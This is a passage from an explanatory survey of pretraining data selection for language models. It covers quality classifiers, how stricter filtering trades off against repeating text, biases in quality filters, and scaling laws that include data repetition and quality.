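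The probability is useful mainly for ranking documents. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that classifier scores cluster near zero, so a fixed cutoff such as 0.5 could reject nearly everything. Li and colleagues instead kept the top 10% of documents.

Li and colleagues took their good examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from highly rated posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Earlier filters had mostly used Wikipedia, books or web pages popular on Reddit. To test their choice, they trained models of 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens selected in different ways. The scores again run from 0 for random guessing to 100.

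| Good examples | Share of documents kept | Score on 22 main tasks | Score on all 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 21.4 |
| Instructions and explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 21.5 |
| Instructions and explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 20.3 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 19.1 |
| Pages popular on Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 18.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit | 10% | 37.5 | 20.0 |

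Changing the examples of good text moved the main score by up to 6.3 points, while doubling the share of text kept moved it by 2.3. A model trained on the published RefinedWeb dataset, with no such classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale, so selecting the tenth of the web most like Wikipedia seems to have been worse than not selecting at all. The 10% cutoff is also less firmly established than it looks, since keeping 15% did just as well across all 53 tasks.

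In smaller runs, with models of 1.4 billion parameters, fastText scored highest at 30.2, compared with 29.0 for perplexity, 28.6 for asking a language model whether each document was helpful, and 27.5 for no further filtering. Keeping the pages that other pages were most likely to link to gave 26.1, which was worse than no further filtering. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in identifying good training data.

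### How a large model would rate the text

FineWeb-Edu's score starts with ratings from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's language model. Penedo and colleagues had the model rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points as a page met successive criteria. They told it to focus on knowledge at primary and middle school level because otherwise it might have favoured highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers.

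Rating all of FineWeb this way would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small program to imitate the ratings. An embedding model first turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear formula converts those numbers into a predicted rating. Rating FineWeb with this program still took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors. *MiniCPM4*, a 2025 report on language models for small devices, cites the amount of computing such classifiers need as a reason for choosing fastText instead.

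According to *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), the embedding model handles at most 512 tokens at a time, so the score of a long article may depend mostly on its opening.

Penedo and colleagues rounded the predicted ratings to whole numbers, so a raw prediction of about 2.5 was enough to reach their cutoff of 3. They chose this cutoff to balance performance on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning against performance on others, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks a sensible ending to a passage. When they trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, selecting text this way raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

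These are large gains on tests that resemble the text the filter selects. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu also predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and program code better than the one trained on FineWeb, despite its weakness on ordinary web pages. A developer who cared most about ordinary web pages would have had little reason to set the cutoff at 3.

### Why stricter filtering can hurt

If a score measured usefulness accurately, a stricter cutoff would always give better text, as long as enough of it remained. Gao (2021) tested this in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, using a fastText classifier that compared Common Crawl with pages popular on Reddit. He built six 40-gigabyte training sets, discarding between 41% and 93% of the documents. He started with more of the crawl when the filter was stricter, so a shortage of text cannot explain the results.

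Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose with stricter filtering and then fell. The strictest filter produced the best model on almost none of the tasks, and the best cutoff varied by task. Gao attributes the decline to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A mild filter mostly removes spam, which looks nothing like a popular web page. A very strict filter chooses among decent documents, where the score mainly measures how closely each one resembles something Reddit users would share.

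To check this explanation, Gao measured how much of the surviving text resembled novels or medical abstracts. The share of book-like text stayed roughly constant until the filter had discarded about 60% of the documents, then dropped sharply. The share of medical text declined even earlier. Both declines began before accuracy fell on the related tasks, which is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

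Li and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results when they discarded 90% of the documents left after rule-based cleaning. The two findings are compatible because the classifiers were trained on different examples of good text. When Li and colleagues used pages popular on Reddit as their good examples, as Gao had, they got the worst score in their comparison.

### Better benchmark scores without better prediction of the good examples

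Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that it is only partly true that such classifiers work by finding web text similar to the good examples, though developers commonly assume it. They trained models of 350 million parameters on web text filtered with several sets of good examples. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on the easier ARC questions, but beyond a certain point it made the models worse at predicting the good examples. With two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the good examples less well than a model trained on unfiltered text.

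The reason lies in what a classifier calculates. An ideal classifier gives a document the score

score = p(good) ÷ (p(good) + p(web)),

where p(good) is how common that kind of document is among the good examples and p(web) is how common it is on the web. Suppose that news reports make up 20% of both collections, while step-by-step explanations make up 10% of the good examples and 1% of the web. News reports then score 0.5 and explanations 0.91, even though news is twice as common among the good examples. A strict filter would keep the explanations and drop the news, and a model trained on the result would predict a fifth of the good examples badly.

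The classifier therefore filters the good examples too, by giving higher scores to those that look least like the web. Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing one set of good examples into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The top group was also the most similar to the science questions, which explains how accuracy on those questions could rise while overall prediction got worse.

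In another experiment, the researchers used a classifier to select the top 20% of a crawl and trained one model directly on that text. They also used the same text as the good examples for a new classifier, and trained a second model on the top 1% of the crawl as ranked by that classifier. The first model reached 50.1% accuracy and the second 53.8%. Text of the kind a developer has labelled "good" is therefore not necessarily the best training data.

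The classifiers also learned irrelevant features. One set of good examples happened to contain short texts, so its classifier learned to score short texts higher. This bias disappeared only when the researchers matched the lengths of the ordinary web pages to those of the good examples. The experiments used small models and mostly multiple-choice tests, so the size of the effects may not carry over to large models, although the formula doesn't depend on model size.

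### How far classifiers agree

Two quality classifiers can select mostly different documents. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a dataset built at the chip company NVIDIA, applied the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to the same crawl. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier selected, only 10.1% were selected by both. FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone selected 35.4%, and DCLM's alone selected 54.4%. If both scores measured general usefulness, they should have selected mostly the same documents.

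Of the documents that FineWeb-Edu's classifier selected, 22% also passed DCLM's. If the two classifiers were unrelated, that figure would be about 11%, because DCLM's classifier selects about 11% of web text. The classifiers do have something in common, but each rejects most of the documents that the other accepts.

Su and colleagues used this disagreement to find more text. They combined DCLM's classifier with two new ones, trained on educational ratings from the language models Mixtral and Nemotron. Each classifier sorted the documents into twenty equal groups, and every document received the best of its three ranks. They then trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, using each classifier's selection as the web part of the data.

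| Classifier | Share of web text selected | Average accuracy on ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 59.0% |
| DCLM | 11% | 58.4% |
| Mixtral ratings | 9% | 58.1% |
| Nemotron ratings | 14% | 58.0% |
| DCLM, Mixtral and Nemotron combined | 25% | 59.4% |

The combined selection is more than twice as large as DCLM's and no worse on average. Its one-point lead isn't good evidence that it is better, because the lead comes from a single test of social understanding on which the DCLM model did unusually badly. On the other nine tasks, DCLM averages 60.9% and the combination 60.5%. The larger selection probably also needed less repetition to fill the training run, which would have helped it.

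Combining classifiers enlarges the usable stock without lowering a cutoff. When Li and colleagues doubled the share they kept from 10% to 20%, they admitted documents their classifier had ranked lower, and the score fell. A combination admits documents that another classifier ranks near the top. A clear explanation of photosynthesis, for example, might score poorly with DCLM's classifier because it doesn't read like an answer to a question, yet score highly for educational value.

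The effect on the forecast could be considerable. The DCLM-Baseline recipe would leave an estimated 38T tokens of the indexed web. If combining classifiers enlarged that selection in the same proportion as in the table, from 11% to 25%, the result would be

38T × 25 ÷ 11 ≈ 86T,

which is back inside the forecasters' range of 51T to 204T. This can't continue indefinitely, because with enough different classifiers almost every document would rank highly on one of them. Each addition needs a training experiment to show that the new documents are worth having.

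Classifiers can also recover text that simpler rules would discard. Su and colleagues found that their rule-based filters had removed 18% of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. Exempting highly rated text from these filters raised MMLU accuracy from 54.1% to 57.5%. A similar exemption added only 0.4% more documents to the European Portuguese dataset, so the benefit depends heavily on the rules and the collection.

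Some disagreement between classifiers comes from style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two that Su and colleagues had trained. The average score rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points on the five-point scale, and 5% to 7% of the pages moved from below the cutoff of 3 to above it. These pages had failed because of their presentation, not a lack of information, although the rewriting may have made some pages clearer and so more useful for training.

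The ratings that the classifiers imitate may also be too generous. Human raters who followed the same instructions gave scores 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did. The comparison covered only 100 pages, chosen because rewriting changed their scores the most, so the average gap across the web could be smaller.

### Whose writing scores well

The choice of good examples also affects whose writing passes. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3, which compared web pages with books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit. They used it to score 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Student journalism covers similar events across the country, and the researchers could match each school with census data.

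Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Words such as "I" and "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. The classifier that Nait Saada and colleagues examined favored short texts instead, so neither length preference is much evidence of quality.

Articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher, though these differences were individually modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with an increase of about 1 point, as was a 17-percentage-point rise in the share of adults with a degree. All the social factors together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. The study didn't measure dialect directly, and some of the gap could reflect unmeasured differences in editing or subject matter.

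The filter's scores did not reflect the qualities human judges look for, either. Reliable and unreliable news sources received similar scores. In 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' mark did. Prize-winning plays and poetry scored lower than fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that no corpus is truly general-purpose.

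A developer could reply that a training filter does not need to recognise good poetry or treat student newspapers equally, as long as the resulting model performs well on the intended tasks. This is a good answer for a model with a narrow purpose. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz accept part of it, since they regard a classifier's preference for certain subjects as a problem only when the intended use involves subjects it disfavours.

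The reply is weaker for a general assistant, whose users write in many dialects and about many subjects. The benchmarks behind most cutoffs consist largely of short exam questions in standard English. A filter could discard most informal writing without lowering those scores, so the developer would not notice the loss. The study did not include the newer DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters, which use quite different examples, so it is unclear whether they share the biases of GPT-3's filter.

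### Whether the usable share depends on the task

A developer can identify some bad text without specifying a task. Nait Saada and colleagues propose calling dataset A cleaner than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B at least as well as a model trained on B does. When A is cleaner and there is enough of it, B is a poor choice of training data for any purpose, even for learning to predict B.

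The researchers tested the definition on documents whose words they had shuffled. As expected, training on less-shuffled text generally gave better predictions of more-shuffled text. But they found no such order when they divided real web pages by classifier score. Under the definition, pages with middling scores were cleaner than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, perhaps because the middling pages were more varied. The scores that developers use to set thresholds therefore don't measure quality in this general sense. Nobody has used the definition to estimate how much of the web is bad for every purpose.

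Above that unknown minimum, the usable share depends on the task. In the experiments by Su and colleagues, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection did better on school science questions, while the one trained on DCLM's did better on everyday physical reasoning. The two selections have few documents in common. The forecasters' range of 10–40% is also tied to particular tasks, because it rests on studies that measured how well models answered short English questions and predicted ordinary web pages. A forecast for models meant to do other things could justifiably use a different share.

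## What repeated text is worth compared with worse text

With any quality score, a stricter threshold leaves less text, which a long training run must repeat more often, while a looser one supplies more fresh text of lower quality. A model learns less from a page it has already seen, and also less from a poor page. Researchers compare these two effects using effective tokens, the number of fresh, good tokens that would have trained the model equally well.

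### The value of another pass

Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments with repeated text give one side of the comparison. Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass over a dataset is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximate as

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (passes minus one), e is about 2.718, and D′ is the number of effective tokens. R*, the constant for repeated data, determines how quickly repeats lose value and limits how much they can add. When R is small, D′ is close to the total number of tokens processed.

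The two values of R*, 15.4 and 2.9, come from fits to the same 182 training runs, which used models of 7 million to 9 billion parameters and up to 500 passes. The fit that gives 15.4 assumes that extra parameters lose value when a model is too large for its data, just as extra passes lose value. Without that assumption, the fit attributes the whole shortfall to repetition and gives 2.9. The first fit explains 78% of the variation in the results and the second explains 74%, so the evidence for the larger value is not overwhelming.

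The table gives the value of a dataset after several passes, in multiples of its original size. The last column compares the value of the next repeated token with that of a fresh one, using the larger constant.

| Passes | Value if R* = 15.4 | Value if R* = 2.9 | Value of the next repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 82% |
| 10 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 56% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 3.9 | 8% |

Training on the same text a few times works almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens.

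The figures for 40 passes are much less reliable. According to the law, another pass never does harm, but some models got worse partway through training, and models trained for 44 passes ended with much higher losses than predicted. The researchers left most such runs out of the fit, arguing that a developer would stop training before the damage began. That is reasonable, but it means the law was fitted mostly to runs that did not get worse.

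The law also comes from C4, a fairly ordinary web dataset, but Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found no sign that better text stands up to repetition better. They repeated C4, RefinedWeb and the much stricter DCLM-Baseline many times and measured how well the models predicted C4 text. The gains from further passes shrank in a similar way for all three, which gives some support for using the same constant whatever the threshold.

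### Looser filters and code as substitutes

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested whether Python code could make up for missing text. They trained 4.2-billion-parameter models on 84 billion tokens and tested them on 19 language tasks. Replacing up to half of the text with code did not lower the average score, but replacing more than half lowered it quickly. On two tasks, one of them a reasoning test, scores jumped as soon as the training data included any code. The researchers suggest that models learn from code to keep track of how things change over a long passage.

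The tests of filters started with 178 billion tokens of C4. The perplexity filter left 44 billion, and its benefit outweighed the harm from going over the text nearly twice. Strict deduplication left only 21 billion, which required four passes, and brought no improvement. Under the repetition law, four passes over 21 billion tokens are worth about 78 billion fresh ones, so repetition probably didn't hide a large benefit from deduplication. A developer short of text could have skipped deduplication without lowering these scores, although it may have benefits that the tasks did not measure, such as less memorisation.

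Filtering helped more on OSCAR, a noisier web dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore recommend filtering mainly for noisy data, and otherwise adding code and repeating the mixture. They calculate that doubling a dataset with code and then making four passes gives eight times as many tokens, all about as good as fresh text. Under their own law, the figure is about 7.5 times. The supply of code is a bigger problem for the forecast. The 2022 forecast's upper estimate was about 4T words of code, too little to double even the smallest web stock in the 2024 forecast, 51T tokens.

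### A scaling law that includes quality

The other side of the comparison is the value of worse text. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality term to the equation that Hoffmann and colleagues had used to predict a model's loss:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/(Dᵝ × Qᵞ).

As before, N is model size, D is the number of training tokens and E is the unavoidable error. Q is the quality of the dataset, which ranges from just above 0 to 1, where 1 is clean text. A, B, α, β and γ are constants, and γ determines how strongly poor quality raises the loss.

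To vary the quality, the researchers took part of C4 and replaced half of the tokens in 0% to 50% of the documents with random ones. They set Q to 0.75 when they had damaged a quarter of the documents. They trained small language models for one pass over 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens at seven quality levels, running each combination three times. They ran a similar experiment on English-to-German translation, blanking out half of the tokens in the chosen sentence pairs.

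| Task | B | β | γ | E | γ ÷ β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | 1,442 | 0.396 | 0.401 | 3.44 | 1.01 |
| Translation | 140 | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.07 | 0.69 |

The model size did not change within each experiment, so the fitted E also includes the error due to model size. The last column follows from rearranging the formula. Since Dᵝ × Qᵞ is the same as (D × Q^(γ/β))ᵝ, the effective number of tokens is

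effective tokens = D × Q^(γ/β).

Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that language models are robust to moderate damage because γ is well below 1. But γ describes the effect of damage on the loss, while the effect on the equivalent number of clean tokens depends on γ ÷ β, which is almost exactly 1 for next-token prediction. If half the documents in a dataset are damaged, the dataset is therefore worth about as much as its clean half alone. The damaged documents add almost nothing, whereas in translation the same calculation gives a damaged sentence pair about a quarter of the value of a clean one.

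These values are probably too low for ordinary poor web text. A filter may reject a hotel listing or a celebrity story, but the words are still in a normal order, and a model can learn grammar and some facts from them. A document with every second token replaced at random gives the model misleading context throughout. However, real web text has faults that random replacement does not imitate, such as the same advertisement on thousands of pages.

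Subramanyam and colleagues checked their artificial noise by using an embedding model to compare clean documents with their damaged versions. The similarity fell steadily as the damage increased, which confirms that the noise removes meaning, but the check did not include any naturally poor pages. For a real crawl, they suggest combining several measures of poor quality, with weights that the developer chooses or estimates from small experiments. The formula then works only as well as those weights do. It is useful for expressing the value of worse text, but the experiments don't establish that value for the pages that web filters reject.

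### Where the two costs are equal

The repetition law gives the value of the next repeated token as e^(−R/R*) of a fresh one. If a fresh but worse token is worth a fraction w of a good one, the developer should start admitting worse text when the two values are equal, which happens at

R = R* × ln(1/w) repeats.

As an illustration, suppose that a worse token is worth half a fresh good one. With R* at 15.4, the break-even point is

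15.4 × ln 2 ≈ 10.7 repeats,

or between 11 and 12 passes. A developer with 100 billion good tokens should therefore keep repeating them until the training run reaches about 1.17T tokens, and only then add worse text. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumed value and on the constant.

| Value of a worse token | Repeats before worse text is better, R* = 15.4 | The same, R* = 2.9 |
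|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 75% | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 21.3 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 35.4 | 6.7 |

A mistake near the break-even point does little harm. In the same illustration, with a run of 2T tokens, repeating the good text 20 times gives about 1.19T effective tokens. Switching to fresh, worse text at the break-even point gives about 1.29T, only 8% more.

The calculation assumes that each token of worse text has the same value. In practice, if the good text leaves out a subject, the first pages about it may be worth a lot even if they are badly written, and the ten-thousandth very little. The 2024 forecast, which uses a multiplier of at most 5, doesn't compare repeated text with worse text, because it treats filtering and repetition as independent.

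Many experiments compare two whole datasets instead of looking for the best moment to switch. For example, a developer might make ten passes over a strict selection, or one pass over a set ten times as large that contains it. Under the law, the ten passes are worth 7.8 times as much as one pass over the strict selection. The larger set is worth 1 + 9w times as much, where w is the value of the added text relative to good text. The strict selection is therefore better if w is less than about 0.76.

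### Ten passes over a strict selection

Fang and colleagues tested almost exactly this choice. DCLM-Baseline is the highest-scoring tenth of a reproduction of RefinedWeb, so they trained some models on up to ten passes over parts of DCLM-Baseline and others on a single pass over RefinedWeb text, using the same total number of tokens for both. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on 252 billion tokens, so ten passes used only about 25 billion unique tokens from DCLM-Baseline.

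The repeated strict text gave better average results across 22 tasks than the single pass at every computing budget tested. The advantage was larger on MMLU. Under the law, this would mean that the text outside the top tenth is worth less than about three quarters of the text inside it, at least for these tasks.

The result depended on changing the weight decay, a training setting that continually pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. With the usual setting, ten passes harmed performance considerably more. The table gives the scores of the largest models trained on DCLM-Baseline, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.

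| Passes | Usual weight decay | Twice as strong | Three times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With the best weight decay for each case, a model trained on ten passes over the same text scored 2.7 points below one trained on a single pass over fresh text of the same quality. With the usual weight decay, the gap was 6.1 points. Stronger weight decay made no difference with a single pass, so its benefit is specific to repeated text.

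When Fang and colleagues held the model size and training length fixed and kept reducing the number of unique tokens, repeating the strictly selected text eventually gave worse results than a single pass over RefinedWeb. Models trained on more tokens per parameter could tolerate more repeats, while larger models trained on the same number of tokens could tolerate fewer. A strict selection is therefore more attractive when a model is overtrained.

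The experiment also compares only two thresholds, and it allows repetition with only one of them. A selection three times as large, used three or four times, might have beaten both. Fang and colleagues expect that when text is much scarcer than computing power, a couple of passes over RefinedWeb would beat a very large number of passes over DCLM-Baseline.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how much more useful repeated text becomes with stronger regularisation, the general name for methods that discourage memorisation. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes made the models worse. The best setting for their larger models was 3.2, about thirty times stronger. With weight decay tuned this way, the models benefited from 8 to 16 passes and kept improving as they grew. The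 researchers also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that with unlimited computing power, the ordinary method would need about five times as much text to match their best combination of methods.

A later study suggests that the repetition law needs revising for such methods. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that strong weight decay reduced the loss of a 257-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens from 3.88 to 3.42. Also training the model on passages with randomly hidden tokens gave a further improvement, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. In their experiments, a shortage of text hurt large models more than small ones, and a law that includes this effect fitted better than the 2023 law from Muennighoff and colleagues. The 2023 experiments kept weight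 decay at 0.1, so their constant probably undervalues repeats for developers who tune weight decay. It is uncertain how far the newer results apply to training on trillions of tokens, since the experiments used at most a few hundred million.

### Repeating some documents more than others

A developer can repeat some documents more often than others. DCLM-Baseline already contains accidental repeats of some documents because its builders removed duplicates only within separate portions of the data. Fang and colleagues found that near-copies made up 33% of a small version of the dataset and 83% of a version built from twenty times as many crawl files.

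They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens, chosen from the full dataset in different ways. They ranked each document by its classifier score and by its number of copies, then used the worse of the two ranks.

| Selection | Average score on 22 tasks | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of duplicates, with all their copies | 34.1 | 25.1% |
| Random documents after removing all duplicates | 41.7 | 28.5% |
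| Random documents, duplicates not removed first | 44.4 | 42.2% |
| Documents with many copies, one copy of each | 45.8 | 40.0% |
| Highest-ranked documents, one copy of each | 46.1 | 46.0% |
| Up to four copies, more for higher-ranked documents | 46.0 | 44.2% |

The first row keeps duplicates in the same proportions as the full dataset and gives by far the worst result, with MMLU accuracy at the level of guessing. The third row contains few duplicates, like any small random sample, but favours pages that had many copies. Those pages seem to be better than average, which agrees with what the FineWeb team found when it removed duplicates across crawls. The number of copies can therefore serve as a rough quality score.

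With so much text to choose from, repeating the best documents brought no benefit. Fang and colleagues then created a shortage by starting with only 280 billion tokens, including duplicates, and again selecting 138 billion. Using each selected document about three times scored 40.4. Giving the best ones up to five copies and the others fewer scored 41.2. Both scores are well above the 34.1 for the unadjusted duplicates, so most of the improvement came from avoiding very uneven repetition. The repetition law doesn't cover uneven repetition, because it describes full passes over a dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier study in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times did noticeable harm.

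The ten-pass result may not hold for the full DCLM-Baseline, because the models in that experiment trained on small random samples with few duplicates. Ten passes over all 3.8T tokens would show a model the most-copied pages far more than ten times. In a separate test with 12-billion-parameter models, training on the version with duplicates scored 1.7 points higher than training on a deduplicated version after one pass, but 0.5 points lower after ten. The difference at ten passes is small, but Fang and colleagues expect deduplication to matter more as training runs grow and repeats increase.

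### Strict filtering of the German web

Most languages have much less web text than English, so a strict filter forces developers to repeat text much sooner. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, tested whether strict filtering is still worthwhile in German. They began with the 496 million documents in the German part of FineWeb2, a multilingual web dataset that had already been deduplicated and put through basic filters. These documents contain about 385 billion tokens, judging by the average document length in a random sample.

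The researchers trained three classifiers. One selected any coherent text, another selected documents with a lot of factual information, and the strictest selected clear, textbook-style explanations. About 5% of the documents passed all three. They then trained models of 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens from each selection, repeating text where necessary.

| Selection | Unique tokens used | Passes | Average score on six benchmarks |
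|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 billion | 1.0 | 34.4 |
| Coherent | 100 billion | 1.0 | 36.5 |
| Informative | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Educational | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.6 |
| Passed all three filters | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| Another team's strict selection | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1 |

The strictest of their own selections beat the random sample by 4.9 points, and by 5.1 points with models of 1 billion parameters. The advantage remained after further training on instructions and answers. Three other language models then judged 24% of the answers correct for the larger model trained on the strictest selection, compared with 18% for the model trained on the random sample.

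Repetition did little harm in these runs. Under the law, 3.6 passes over 28 billion tokens are worth about 94 billion fresh ones, so the selected text needed to be only slightly better than average to beat the random sample. The other team's selection did worse than the random sample, even though making 4.8 passes should have been equivalent to losing only about 9% of the tokens. The problem was therefore probably the selection. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weaker language models that the other team used to rate documents.

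The random sample is also a weak baseline. Training on text that passed the lenient coherence filter, which rejected only about 40% of the documents, gained 2.1 of the 4.9 points without any repetition. Most of the remaining gain came from school science questions, which resemble the educational text that the strict filter favours. The model trained on the coherent selection did slightly better on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. A developer who wanted a broad German model might reasonably choose the informative selection, which has more than twice as much text as the strictest one and scored only 1.2 points lower.

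Training on ordinary text first did not help. A model trained on 50 billion randomly selected tokens and then on 50 billion from the strictest selection scored 37.6, compared with 39.2 for one trained only on the strictest selection. The law would predict this, since the second and third passes over good text are nearly as valuable as the first.

Aynetdinov and colleagues also doubled the training length to 200 billion tokens, or about seven passes over the strictest selection. The 350-million-parameter model's score rose by 0.9 points and the 1-billion-parameter model's by 2.1, and the smaller model still scored well above one trained on 200 billion fresh, randomly selected tokens. Seven passes is still below the break-even point for text worth half as much. Training on 1 trillion tokens, the length used for the earlier German model LLäMmlein, would take about 36 passes over the strictest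 selection, far more than the study tested.

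## How the best threshold changes with training compute

Longer training runs have to repeat their data more, so a cutoff that suits a short run can be too strict for a long one. Researchers first measured this effect in models that learn from captioned images, and later studies found signs of it in language models. Mohri and colleagues drew the strongest conclusion, that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all.

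### A filter that wins short runs and loses long ones

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, trained models to match images with their captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs from the web and applied the kind of filter used to build LAION, a popular public dataset. The filter keeps a pair only if its image and caption are similar enough, as measured by another model. It kept 10% of the pairs.

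When both models had processed 128 million pairs, the one trained on the filtered selection scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tasks. It had been through its selection ten times by then, and the other had been through the unfiltered pool once. The lead then shrank, and beyond about 450 million pairs, or about 35 passes through the filtered selection, the model trained on the unfiltered pool scored higher.

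To explain the reversal, the researchers start from an ordinary learning curve,

error = a × nᵇ + d,

where n is the number of pairs processed and a, b and d are fitted constants. The exponent b is negative, and the further it is below zero, the faster the model learns. They assume that repetition weakens this exponent by half every τ passes:

b after k repeats = b × (1/2)^(k/τ).

The half-life τ is longer for more varied data. Muennighoff and colleagues' repetition law instead discounts the number of tokens. Goyal and colleagues argue that this approach cannot describe a mixture of good and bad data.

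When the pairs were ranked by quality and b was fitted separately for each tenth, b was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth-best. After four passes, the model learned less from another pass over the best tenth than from a first pass over the fourth-best, which fits a half-life of roughly four passes. The model trained on the unfiltered pool took much longer to overtake the filtered model, which had built up a large lead, partly because the pool also contained the worst pairs.

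Loosening the filter gradually as compute grows works better than choosing between a strict filter and none. According to the fitted curves, the best choice is to keep the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million pairs, the top 20% for 100 to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Results from actual training runs matched the curves at both ends, with 10% best at 32 million pairs and 30% best at 640 million.

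The exact crossing points don't apply to language models. These image models learn by comparing each image with many captions, so a pool ten times as large offers a hundred times as many comparisons. The researchers suggested that the reversal could come much later with a larger pool, and they did not know whether their fitted constants would hold for a pool a hundred times as large.

### Looser filters for language models

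Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, found a similar shift in text. They ranked web pages by similarity to benchmark tasks and estimated the best share to keep at each compute budget. For the rule-cleaned pages from which DCLM-Baseline was selected, the fitted relationship is

best share to keep (in %) = 0.006 × C^0.14,

where C is training compute in FLOP. The best share moved from 3% towards 10% as compute increased, and the formula gives 10% at 10²³ FLOP. For Nemotron-CC the exponent is 0.25 and the predicted share at the same budget is 30%. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the best share for one dataset and triples it for the other.

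Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend using quality classifiers and models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They found no clear trend once they allowed for random variation between runs, and they suspect that the other team's result depends on extrapolation. But they chose their cutoffs so that no model had to repeat text, which means their experiment excluded what may be the main reason to loosen a filter. Their result suggests that greater compute is a weak reason to accept worse text while good text is still plentiful.

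### The InfoLaw formula

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, studied mixtures that train a model on good text more often than bad. The team, mainly at ByteDance, started with 3.7T tokens of deduplicated English web text. They scored each document by averaging its FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifier scores, then divided the text into six groups, from the best 5% to the worst 20%.

An early comparison of two 850-million-parameter models showed why the mixture matters. One mixture repeated the best group about 16 times and the other about 10 times. The models did equally well at first, but the one with more repetition improved more slowly later and finished with a higher loss.

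The formula treats training as the accumulation of information. Each quality group contributes

information = f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR / log K)),

and the total is the sum over all groups. Here f is the value of a token from that group, M is the number of unique tokens used from it, R is the number of passes over them, and K is the total number of training tokens. The constant λ determines how quickly the model exhausts a text. It increases with model size, so a larger model gets less from each further repeat. The predicted loss is then

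loss = 3.74 × information^(−0.044).

In the best fit, each group's tokens are worth about 40% as much as those in the next better group. Compared with tokens in the top group, those in the second are worth 40% as much, those in the third 16% and those in the fourth 6%. The researchers found almost the same ratio when they repeated part of the study on RefinedWeb, but RefinedWeb also comes from Common Crawl, so the ratio may not hold for other kinds of text.

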